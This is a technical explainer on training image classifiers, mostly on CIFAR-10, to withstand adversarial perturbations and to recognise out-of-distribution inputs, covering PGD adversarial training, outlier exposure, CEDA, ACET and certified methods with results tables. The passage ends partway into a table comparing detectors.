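# Training image classifiers to handle both adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs

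## Adversarial inputs, out-of-distribution inputs, and the training against each

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. It learns from labelled examples and is usually right on new pictures of the same kind, but adversarial and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs cause errors. An adversarial input is a picture of a known class that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier gives the wrong class. An OOD input is a picture that belongs to none of the classes on the list, so any class the classifier gives is wrong. The standard remedy for adversarial inputs is adversarial training, which trains the network on altered pictures with their correct labels. For OOD inputs, confidence-enhanced training trains the network to give every class about the same probability. Joint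 training uses both methods on one network.

Most researchers have worked on one problem or the other. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, survey the smaller body of work that addresses both, and point out that deployed systems can receive both kinds of input. A self-driving car may encounter a doctored road sign as well as an object missing from the training set.

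Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, which is also a convenient running example. It is a small dataset of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship, truck), with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a new photograph of a horse from the same source is in-distribution, while a photograph of a house number is OOD.

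### Softmax and confidence

The network takes in 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels, three colour values each) and puts out ten, one per class. These ten outputs are the logits, and the class with the largest logit is the answer. To turn logits *z* into probabilities, the classifier applies the softmax function:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{10} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the classifier gives the horse photograph a logit of 6 for horse, 3 for deer, 2 for dog and 0 for each of the other seven classes. Softmax converts these logits to probabilities of 92% for horse, 4.6% for deer, 1.7% for dog and about 0.2% for each of the others. The classifier's confidence is the largest probability, here 92%.

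That number is easy to overinterpret. The exponential grows so fast that raising the horse logit from 6 to 7 lifts the confidence from 92% to 97%, and *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) traces many confident mistakes to this rapid growth. The ten probabilities also always sum to one, so the output has no place for "none of these". The closest it can get is 10% for every class.

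### The two failures

*Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (Augustin, Meinke and Hein, 2020) shows how badly an ordinary classifier handles adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs. A conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 96.2%, meaning that it classified that share of the unaltered test images correctly. Its robust accuracy, the share of in-distribution test images it still classified correctly under the strongest attack tried, was 0.0% when an attacker could make a small change to each image.

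Two definitions of a "small" change are common, and both set a perturbation budget, ε. An ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each pixel value separately. The usual CIFAR-10 setting is 8/255, or 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale in which computers store colour. An ℓ2 budget limits the length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Augustin and colleagues used an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Robust accuracies under these two budgets should not be ranked together, because changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

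The same network had an average confidence of 62% on images from several OOD collections, where 10% would have been appropriate. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that a small network for handwritten digits classified random noise as a digit with an average confidence of 91%.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts the network's parameters θ to make a loss small on average. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log *p*<sub>y</sub>, where *p*<sub>y</sub> is the probability of the correct class *y*. At 92% for horse the loss is 0.08; at 1% it would be 4.6. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside this objective:

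$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

For an image *x* with label *y*, the inner maximum is the highest loss that any change δ within the budget can produce. The outer minimum is the lowest average of this loss over the training images that any choice of parameters can achieve. The label stays fixed because a picture of a horse still shows a horse after all 3,072 of its pixel values change slightly.

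Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). For CIFAR-10, they ran seven steps, with a step size of 2 and ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. One attack on the horse photograph goes as follows.

1. Add a random amount between −8 and +8 to every pixel value. A value that was 120 might become 117.
2. Run the altered image through the network, compute the cross-entropy loss for "horse", and work backwards through the network to the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value. The sign of the gradient shows whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss.
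3. Move every pixel value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss. The 117 becomes 119.
4. Project: bring any value that has left the permitted range back to its edge. Our pixel may lie anywhere from 112 to 128, so 119 stands. If it keeps climbing it reaches 127 after the fifth step, and the sixth would take it to 129, which the projection cuts to 128.
5. Go back to the second step with the new image, until seven rounds are over.

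In symbols, with Π for the projection and α for the step size, each round computes

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big).$$

The training procedure then takes one ordinary step on θ, using the altered horse instead of the original. It repeats the attack from scratch on the next batch because the most effective changes shift as the network learns. With seven attack steps, each batch needs about eight forward and backward passes through the network, compared with one in ordinary training.

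In 2017, researchers did not know whether such a rough search was good enough, because the loss around an image has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They also found that adversarial training requires a strong enough attack and a big enough network. When the perturbation budget is large, a network trained against the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a faster single-step attack, fits the narrow set of images that FGSM produces and shows no resistance to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD ended up predicting a single class for every image.

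Their wide CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% clean accuracy, against 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. Its accuracy under attack was 56.1% with FGSM, 50.0% with seven-step PGD and 45.8% with twenty-step PGD. Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, because a better attack may lower it.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are forms of PGD that adapt their step size and maximise different losses, one searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class, and one uses no gradients. AutoAttack counts an image as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

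The variety matters because plain PGD on cross-entropy can stall. When the correct class has a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the loss is practically zero, and rounding makes it exactly zero, so the attack has no direction to follow. A defence can cause this just by having large logits, without being more robust. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on one published network by dividing its logits by a constant, which doesn't change its decisions. The same PGD attack then measured the network's robustness much more accurately. AutoAttack lowered the reported robust accuracy of 48 of 49 published models, 13 of them by more than 10 points. One defence fell from a reported 31.4% to 0%. The Mądry network lost only 3 points, to 44.04%, so the conjecture about gradient attacks held reasonably well for that network.

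Robust accuracy has improved considerably since then. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores with AutoAttack. Among the 98 models for CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the highest robust accuracy is 75.28%, from a model with 93.6% clean accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a different network first on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, so it is safer to cite the top accuracy than the top model. Adversarially trained models still have lower clean accuracy. The best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison scores 99.5%, and the average robust model scores 12 points less. Part of this gap comes from the robust models' older designs. When they are compared with ordinary networks of the same or a closely related architecture, the average gap is 7.6 points, which is probably a fairer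 estimate of how much the training itself reduces clean accuracy.

### Accepting, rejecting, and measuring the choice

It would be better for the classifier not to label the house number at all. To allow this, the system computes a detection score from the network's output and rejects the image when the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. The simplest score is the network's confidence, which is its largest softmax probability. The system could, for example, accept the image if the confidence is above 50% and otherwise send it to a person.

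Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this as a baseline, and it works better than the figures above suggest. Their CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 72% on photographs of scenes, which look nothing like its ten classes. But its confidence on real CIFAR-10 images was usually higher still, and a detector needs only that difference. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen in-distribution image is scored as more familiar than a randomly chosen OOD image. Random guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The baseline scored 95% on the scene photographs.

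The AUROC does not depend on any threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods but less informative for someone who has to choose a threshold. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, measures performance at a single threshold. It is the share of OOD images the detector accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution images (9,500 of the 10,000 in the CIFAR-10 test set), so lower is better. Karunanayake and colleagues define it this way, but some papers swap the two groups and use FPR95 to mean the share of in-distribution images wrongly rejected when the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones. The swap can change FPR95 a great deal, though it does not affect the AUROC.

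### Outlier exposure

A threshold works better if the network has learned to be unsure about unfamiliar images in the first place. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, teach this with a second set of training images, the outlier set, which contains none of the known classes and needs no labels. Their objective has two terms:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{labelled}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{outliers}}\Big[-\tfrac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\log p_k(x')\Big]$$

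The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy on labelled images. The second is the cross-entropy between the network's output and the uniform distribution, which gives each of the ten classes 10%, and λ sets its weight. An outlier with the logits of the earlier example, which gave horse 92%, would have a second term of 4.98. The minimum is log 10, about 2.30, which the network reaches only when all ten probabilities are equal. The gradient of this term with respect to each logit is the class's probability minus 0.1, so a training step lowers the horse logit sharply and raises the other nine slightly.

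For CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues continued training an already trained network for ten epochs (passes through the data) with λ = 0.5. They took the outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small web images, after removing every image that also appears in CIFAR. They then tested on OOD collections that were not used in training. The average AUROC of the confidence score rose from 89.3% to 97.8%. Their FPR95 fell from 34.9% to 9.5%, but they use the swapped version, which is the share of in-distribution images rejected when the detector catches 95% of the OOD images.

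Outlier exposure is the simplest of several methods that lower confidence outside the training classes. It keeps the architecture unchanged, adds one term to the loss and trains on the outliers without modifying them. Adversarial Confidence Enhanced Training (ACET), which gives this family its name here, first perturbs each outlier adversarially to raise the classifier's confidence on it, then trains on the result. Augustin and colleagues therefore describe outlier exposure as ACET without the inner maximisation. The term "confidence enhanced" may confuse newcomers, since the training lowers confidence on outliers. It refers to making high confidence better evidence that an image belongs to a known class.

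Outlier exposure also has little effect on clean accuracy. In experiments by Augustin and colleagues, it cut the average confidence on OOD images from 62.0% to 31.9%, while clean accuracy was 96.4% with it and 96.2% without it. It did not improve robust accuracy, which stayed at 0.0%.

### Four cases and two goals

An image that reaches a deployed classifier is either in-distribution or out-of-distribution (OOD), and an attacker either has or has not altered it, which gives four cases. Karunanayake and colleagues distinguish two research goals that cover different sets of these cases. The goal of unified robustness is a single method that handles attacks on the classification of in-distribution images and also recognises unaltered OOD images. The goal of robust OOD detection is a detector that still tells in-distribution from OOD images when an attacker targets the detector.

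| Image | Right response | Unified robustness | Robust OOD detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse, unaltered | Accept, label "horse" | Covered | Covered (acceptance only) |
| Horse, attacked | Accept, label "horse" | Covered, for attacks on the label | Covered, for attacks that cause rejection |
| House number, unaltered | Reject | Covered | Covered |
| House number, attacked | Reject | Not covered | Covered |

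The survey defines both goals in terms of a classifier *f* and a detector *g*, where *g* = 1 for in-distribution images and 0 for OOD images. Unified robustness requires *f*(*x* + δ) = *f*(*x*) for every δ within the budget, and a correct *g*(*x*) on unaltered images. Robust OOD detection requires *g*(*x* + δ) to be correct for every such δ, whether *x* is in-distribution or OOD. The condition on *f* is weak, since a classifier that gives every image the same label satisfies it. Robust accuracy is a more useful test because it also requires the label to be correct. The survey also includes methods that detect attacked images under unified robustness, which raises the separate question of whether rejecting an attacked in-distribution image should count as a success.

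To attack the detector, the attacker runs PGD as before but follows the gradient of the detection score instead of the classification loss. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) names the two possible directions. An OOD→ID attack makes the detector accept the house number as in-distribution, and an ID→OOD attack makes it reject the horse as out-of-distribution. Attacks in both directions at once are strictly harder to withstand than either alone, because the attacker can push the two groups of scores towards each other.

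The corresponding measure is the worst-case AUROC, the AUROC after such an attack, which is hard to interpret without knowing which images the attacker could alter. Augustin and colleagues attacked only the OOD images, with an ℓ2 budget of 1.0. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier had an AUROC of 94.2% without an attack and 1.6% with one. Under attack, the detector does much worse than chance, because an altered OOD image almost always gets a higher confidence than a CIFAR-10 image drawn at random.

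A model can succeed at one goal and fail at the other on the same image. Suppose an attack on the horse image lowers the probability of "horse" from 92% to 35%, with every other class lower still. The label is still correct, so the image counts toward robust accuracy, but a detector with a threshold of 50% rejects it. If the attack instead produces 92% for "deer", the detector correctly accepts the image as in-distribution, but the classifier mislabels it.

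## Training a classifier to be unsure outside its training data

Outlier exposure lowers confidence by retraining the network. Changing only the rule that turns a trained network's logits into a confidence or a rejection would take less compute. However, a theorem in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) suggests that this is unlikely to work in ReLU networks, the most common kind, at least for inputs far enough from the training data. The paper also proposes two training methods, CEDA and ACET, that lower confidence on noise images.

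### Why confidence grows with distance

Most image classifiers are ReLU networks. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Nearly everything else in the network multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants. So as long as the same ReLUs have positive inputs, the whole network is a single affine function, *f*(*x*) = *Vx* + *a*, where the matrix *V* has one row *v*<sub>k</sub> for each class. The inputs that share one such function form a linear region. There are finitely many linear regions, and each is convex, so a straight line between any two points in a region stays inside it.

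The proof multiplies all the values of an input *x* by a growing factor *t*, which moves the input along a single ray through this space.

1. Once the ray has left a region it cannot come back, because the region would then have to contain the whole stretch in between. With finitely many regions, the ray must end up in one of them and stay there.
2. In that last region the logit of class *k* is *t*⟨*v*<sub>k</sub>, *x*⟩ + *a*<sub>k</sub>, a straight line in *t* whose slope is the inner product ⟨*v*<sub>k</sub>, *x*⟩.
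3. The class with the steepest slope eventually leads, and its gap over every other class grows without bound. Softmax depends only on the gaps, so the probability of the leading class tends to 1.

The theorem requires that no region's matrix *V* has two identical rows. Then, for almost every *x*, there is a class *k* with

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \frac{e^{f_k(tx)}}{\sum_{j} e^{f_j(tx)}} = 1.$$

"Almost every" excludes the directions in which two classes tie for the steepest slope, which have zero volume. Hein and colleagues consider the condition on *V* very weak because they can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating it, and they know of no way to train one to violate it.

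A two-class network with logits 2*t* and *t* shows the effect. The gap is *t*, and the confidence is

$$\frac{e^{2t}}{e^{2t}+e^{t}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The network's confidence is 73% at *t* = 1, 95% at *t* = 3, and 99.995% at *t* = 10. If the training data all lie between *t* = 1 and *t* = 3, the network is most confident about inputs unlike anything in its training set.

Temperature rescaling, a common change to the output rule, divides all logits by a constant *T* before the softmax. With *T* = 10, the confidence at *t* = 10 drops to 73%, but it is back at 99.995% by *t* = 100. At any temperature, the point at *t* = 10 also has a higher confidence than the point at *t* = 3, so a rule that rejects inputs below a confidence threshold accepts the distant point whenever it accepts the familiar one. This argument applies to rules that treat higher confidence as a sign of familiarity. The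 theorem does not apply to a rule that also rejects unusually large logits, which would catch the point at *t* = 10.

Hein and colleagues point out a more important limit, which is that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and an image cannot be scaled up indefinitely. To test how much of the effect remains, they took 10,000 images of uniform random noise and found the smallest factor by which each had to be multiplied for the network to reach 99.9% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the median factor was 8.1. When they clipped the scaled noise back to the permitted range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images. The clipped images are valid but odd, since scaling by 8.1 and clipping sets about 88% of the values to the maximum.

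### Changing the architecture

Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis function (RBF) networks become unsure far from their training data. The logits of these networks are weighted sums of terms exp(−γ‖*x* − *x*<sub>l</sub>‖²), one for each training point *x*<sub>l</sub>. Every term shrinks towards zero as *x* moves away from the training points, so all the logits approach zero and the probabilities approach 1/*K* for *K* classes. In a ReLU network the logits keep growing instead, and Hein and colleagues conclude that only a different architecture can completely prevent high confidence far from the training data.

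Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, built one, which they call Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU). It keeps the ReLU classifier and adds two density estimates, *p*(*x*|in) for the training data and *p*(*x*|out) for a large outlier set. The final probability of class *y* is

$$p(y|x) = \frac{p(y|x,\text{in})\,p(x|\text{in}) + \frac{\lambda}{K}\,p(x|\text{out})}{p(x|\text{in}) + \lambda\,p(x|\text{out})}.$$

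Both densities are mixtures of Gaussians, and Meinke and Hein force the outlier Gaussians to be wider. Far from all the data, the wider Gaussians dominate, so the formula tends to 1/*K* however confident the ReLU part becomes. The test error on CIFAR-10 was 5.8%, compared with 5.6% for an ordinary network.

Other methods give similar guarantees. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose probability dominates those of the original classes far from the data. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) combines the classifier with a second network that separates in-distribution from OOD images. A simple Bayesian network, which averages over many plausible settings of its weights, only partly fixes overconfidence far from the data. For two classes, its confidence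 there converges to a constant below 100%, but not necessarily to 50%, according to *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020).

### An earlier confidence loss

For images, which cannot be arbitrarily far away, retraining an ordinary network is still an option. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, had already added a term to the training loss for this purpose:

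$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,p(x))\big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far the predicted probabilities *p*(*x*) are from the uniform distribution 𝒰, and β is a weight. For ten classes, the divergence equals the second term of outlier exposure minus the constant log 10, so the two losses have the same gradients. The methods differ mainly in where their outliers come from.

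Lee and colleagues argued that outliers close to the training data are the most useful. In a two-dimensional toy problem, a network trained with 100 outlier points spread over a large square remained overconfident around the labelled data. When the 100 points came from a smaller square around the data, the network was confident only where the labelled points lay. For images, they trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) together with the classifier. A GAN's generator produces images, and its discriminator is trained to tell them from real ones. They trained the generator to produce images that pass as real and on which the classifier's output is close to uniform, which pushes the images towards the edge of the training distribution.

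The method needed no outlier set. On LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, FPR95 fell from 86.0% to 60.9% for a CIFAR-10 classifier and from 53.7% to 1.1% for a classifier of house-number digits trained on SVHN (Street View House Numbers). Training with a fixed outlier set could give worse results than training without one. When Lee and colleagues used SVHN as the outliers for CIFAR-10, AUROC rose from 46.6% to 99.9% on SVHN itself but fell from 40.7% to 34.8% on LSUN.

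These results are probably optimistic, because Lee and colleagues tuned β and other settings on 1,000 images from each OOD collection. Meinke and Hein later tuned the GAN method only on 80 Million Tiny Images. For CIFAR-10, it then scored an AUROC of 89.9% on LSUN classrooms, against 91.9% for an ordinary network. The comparison is not quite fair to the GAN method, because it ran on VGG, an older architecture. Meinke and Hein used a ResNet for most other methods but could not get an acceptable test error with one for this method.

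### From noise images to attacked noise images

Hein and colleagues did without a generator. Their first method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), uses noise images as outliers and minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{noise}}\Big[\max_k \log p_k(z)\Big].$$

The second term is the logarithm of the confidence on the noise image *z*. With ten classes, it is smallest when the classifier gives each class a probability of 10%, which is also where the outlier exposure term is smallest. They set λ = 1, so half of every batch is noise.

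The two losses approach that minimum differently, however. The gradient of CEDA's second term with respect to the largest logit is 1 minus the confidence, while for outlier exposure it is the confidence minus 0.1. On an outlier with a confidence of 92%, the gradient is 0.08 for CEDA and 0.82 for outlier exposure. At 99.99%, the values are 0.0001 and 0.90, so CEDA's loss barely changes the largest logit on the images where the network is most overconfident. This may be why Augustin and colleagues found the log-confidence harder to optimise and replaced it with the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, describe the difference as typically minor in practice.

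Hein and colleagues make half of the noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images and the other half by drawing pixel values uniformly at random. Pure pixel noise has almost no large-scale structure, so they blur every image with a Gaussian filter whose standard deviation is between 1.0 and 2.5 pixels. Blurring reduces the contrast, so they then rescale the values to the full range from 0 to 1, which produces images that look like soft random blotches.

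Their second method is ACET. They expected that CEDA would need too many noise images to cover the whole noise distribution, and that high-confidence images would remain close to the ones it had covered. ACET therefore trains on the worst image near each noise image:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{noise}}\Big[\max_{\|u-z\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\max_k \log p_k(u)\Big]$$

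The inner search uses PGD, as in adversarial training, but it raises the confidence in any class instead of the loss on a known label. It takes 40 steps of 0.0075, just enough to move a pixel value by the full budget of ε = 0.3. The labelled images stay unaltered.

On the 0-to-255 scale, this budget is about 76, nearly ten times the usual 8 for attacks on CIFAR-10 images. A change that large could seriously damage a photograph of a horse, but blurred noise doesn't belong to any class, and the altered noise images that Hein and colleagues show have no structure resembling the training classes. The budget would be a problem if an outlier were close to a real training image, because the search could then find an image that does belong to a class, and ACET would train the network to be unsure about it.

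### What the two methods achieved

Hein and colleagues trained ordinary, CEDA and ACET networks on MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. They tested the networks on OOD datasets not used in training, with the same settings throughout, and on noise images attacked with 200 PGD steps at ε = 0.3. Each cell below gives mean confidence / AUROC / FPR95, all in per cent.

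| Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 65.4 / 97.2 / 12.1 | 37.3 / 99.4 / 2.7 | 23.9 / 99.8 / 0.3 |
| MNIST | Letters (EMNIST) | 82.1 / 88.3 / 37.4 | 78.7 / 89.5 / 35.8 | 75.2 / 91.2 / 31.3 |
| MNIST | Attacked noise | 100.0 / 3.1 / 100.0 | 10.2 / 99.8 / 0.2 | 16.2 / 99.2 / 4.2 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 73.2 / 93.8 / 34.8 | 55.1 / 96.0 / 20.9 | 43.5 / 97.3 / 14.0 |
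| SVHN | Classrooms (LSUN) | 72.2 / 94.5 / 32.4 | 36.4 / 98.4 / 8.4 | 14.8 / 99.7 / 1.2 |
| SVHN | Attacked noise | 100.0 / 0.4 / 100.0 | 94.6 / 6.2 / 94.0 | 10.1 / 100.0 / 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 80.0 / 85.0 / 78.3 | 32.7 / 97.8 / 14.6 | 26.3 / 98.1 / 11.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 76.4 / 85.6 / 71.5 | 76.1 / 85.0 / 72.0 | 76.4 / 85.2 / 71.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Classrooms (LSUN) | 73.8 / 87.2 / 66.7 | 73.5 / 86.4 / 68.0 | 74.5 / 85.8 / 67.7 |
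| CIFAR-10 | Attacked noise | 100.0 / 3.5 / 100.0 | 98.5 / 3.2 / 98.3 | 11.2 / 99.9 / 0.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 57.0 / 71.0 / 86.5 | 29.0 / 87.4 / 41.0 | 23.4 / 91.2 / 34.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 56.0 / 71.8 / 85.6 | 54.7 / 71.1 / 85.5 | 53.0 / 72.0 / 86.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Attacked noise | 100.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 98.5 / 1.5 / 98.5 | 1.3 / 99.8 / 0.3 |

CEDA and ACET differ most clearly on attacked noise. Without an attack, both reached the ideal confidence on noise for all four datasets (10%, or 1% for CIFAR-100). Under attack, CEDA's confidence stayed low only on MNIST, where it did slightly better than ACET. On the other three datasets, the attack raised CEDA's confidence above 94%, while ACET's stayed within about one percentage point of the ideal.

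Results on real OOD images are more mixed. The CIFAR-10 network learned to be unsure about house numbers, but neither method made any useful difference on CIFAR-100 objects or classroom photographs. Hein and colleagues attribute such cases to the images being closer in structure to the training classes. Training on blurred noise evidently does little to make a CIFAR-10 network unsure about unfamiliar photographs, and most later work uses natural images as outliers.

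Test error changed little:

| Test error (%) | Ordinary | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| SVHN | 3.53 | 3.50 | 3.52 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.87 | 8.87 | 8.44 |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.97 | 32.74 | 32.24 |

Mean confidence on the CIFAR-10 test images also stayed put, at 94.9% for the ordinary network and 94.8% with ACET.

ACET also lowered confidence on attacked in-distribution images, although it never trains on them. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, mean confidence on attacked CIFAR-10 images was 63.3%, compared with 100% for the ordinary network. The AUROC for separating these images from unaltered test images rose from 3.4% to 51.2%, which is still about chance. On SVHN, ACET's AUROC was 77.8%.

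As the theorem predicts, ACET did not prevent high confidence far from the training data. Hein and colleagues could still reach 99.9% confidence by scaling noise images, though the median factor required for CIFAR-10 rose from 8.1 to 45.3. After clipping, the share of noise images with confidence above 95% fell from 99.9% to 3.4% on CIFAR-10, but only to 50.2% on SVHN. A larger factor also makes the clipped images more alike, which complicates these comparisons. For MNIST, the median factor with ACET was 3 × 10¹⁵, which turns practically any noise image completely white, so the 0.0% measured there is weak evidence of an improvement. The CIFAR-100 comparison is more convincing because the networks with and without ACET both had a median factor of 9.9, and the share fell from 99.8% to 0.0%.

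### Stronger attacks and harder outliers

Later tests used stronger attacks and replaced the noise in ACET's training with images from 80 Million Tiny Images. Meinke and Hein attacked uniform noise with 500 PGD steps and 50 restarts. Under this attack, ACET's AUROC for CIFAR-10 was 99.9%, while outlier exposure's fell to 0.0%.

Bitterwolf and colleagues attacked real OOD images, a harder test. For CIFAR-10, they used a much smaller ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, both to train ACET and to attack all the networks. The attack combined 500 steps of an adaptive form of PGD, five restarts, and altered images transferred from other models. Each cell gives the AUROC before and after the OOD images were attacked.

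| CIFAR-10 classifier | Clean accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | SVHN (%) | Classrooms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1 | 84.3 / 13.0 | 87.7 / 10.6 | 88.9 / 13.6 |
| Outlier exposure | 90.7 | 92.4 / 11.0 | 97.6 / 3.7 | 98.9 / 20.0 |
| CEDA | 88.6 | 91.8 / 31.9 | 97.9 / 25.7 | 98.9 / 53.9 |
| ACET | 89.3 | 90.7 / 74.5 | 96.6 / 88.0 | 98.3 / 91.2 |
| CCU | 91.6 | 93.0 / 23.3 | 97.1 / 14.8 | 99.3 / 38.2 |

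ACET is the only one of the five that remains useful under attack. The theorem guarantees that CCU becomes unsure far from the data, but an attacker can restore its confidence with a barely visible change to an ordinary photograph. Low confidence far from the data does not ensure low confidence around real OOD images, and the latter matters more for a deployed image classifier.

Even the ACET figures are upper bounds, because PGD can fail in a way specific to OOD images. On an unfamiliar input, all the ReLUs in some layer may output zero, which makes the gradient exactly zero. PGD then stalls, and a weak detector can look robust. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that without the transferred images they would have significantly overestimated the robustness of some methods, and they warn that their own figures may still be too high.

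They therefore also trained networks to have a low, proven upper limit on their confidence. Their method computes upper and lower limits for every value in the network when the image may change by up to ε, uses these to calculate the limit on confidence, and trains the network to lower it. For the version they recommend on CIFAR-10, the guaranteed AUROC on CIFAR-100 images was 42.3%. ACET's measured AUROC was much higher, at 74.5%, but its guaranteed AUROC under the same calculation is 0.0%. This means the calculation cannot rule out an attack that reduces ACET's AUROC to zero, although such an attack may not exist.

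ACET has also proved hard to train on larger networks. Augustin and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10 with ResNet50, a 50-layer network, using tiny images as outliers and an ℓ2 budget of 1.0. A 20-step attack was often too weak to find the high-confidence images, and the network became less robust as training went on. They raised the number of steps in stages to 40, but training remained unstable and repeatedly ended with a mean confidence near 10% on the CIFAR-10 test images. The network was then unsure about every image, so its confidence no longer separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

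Training on CIFAR-10 worked with the smaller ResNet18 and a shorter schedule. On CIFAR-100 it failed with both networks in several runs with different attack schedules and data augmentation, and Augustin and colleagues left ACET out of that comparison. Hein and colleagues had reported no such trouble on CIFAR-100, but their outliers were blurred noise, which is much easier to tell from photographs than other photographs are. Network size is therefore only part of the explanation. Training became stable, even with ResNet50, once Augustin and colleagues also attacked the in-distribution images.

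## How much each kind of training costs the other goal

Adversarial training usually makes a classifier worse, and in some experiments much worse, at recognising unaltered OOD images. Outlier exposure does no comparable harm to robust accuracy, but an ordinary network has almost no robust accuracy to begin with. ACET gives some robustness to attacks on in-distribution images. The size of these effects depends on the perturbation budget, the OOD images and the measure used, and researchers only partly understand the causes.

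### Adversarial training with six detectors

Song, Sehwag and colleagues (2020), in *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning*, compared ordinary and adversarial training of a 28-layer wide residual network on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training used the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. They combined the classifier with six OOD detectors. Two of these, outlier exposure and Network Agnostophobia, train on outliers, and Network Agnostophobia uses a loss that makes the output probabilities more even. ODIN needs no special training. It divides the logits by a temperature, changes each image slightly to raise its confidence, and rejects images whose confidence is still low. The Mahalanobis detector uses the network's internal features instead of the logits. It fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and rejects images whose features are far from every Gaussian.

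The last two detectors don't use the classifier. One is an autoencoder trained to reproduce CIFAR-10 images, which rejects images it reproduces badly. The other, Deep-SVDD, uses a separate network to compute features of CIFAR-10 images, fits a sphere around them, and rejects images whose features fall outside it.

The OOD set had 1,000 images from each of six sources: MNIST digits, two photograph collections (VOC12 and ImageNet), assorted internet photographs, and two kinds of pixel noise. The table gives FPR95 in per cent on unaltered OOD images, with ordinary training before the arrow and adversarial training after it. It omits the autoencoder and Deep-SVDD because the classifier's training cannot affect them.

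| OOD images | ODIN | Network Agnostophobia | Mahalanobis | Outlier exposure |
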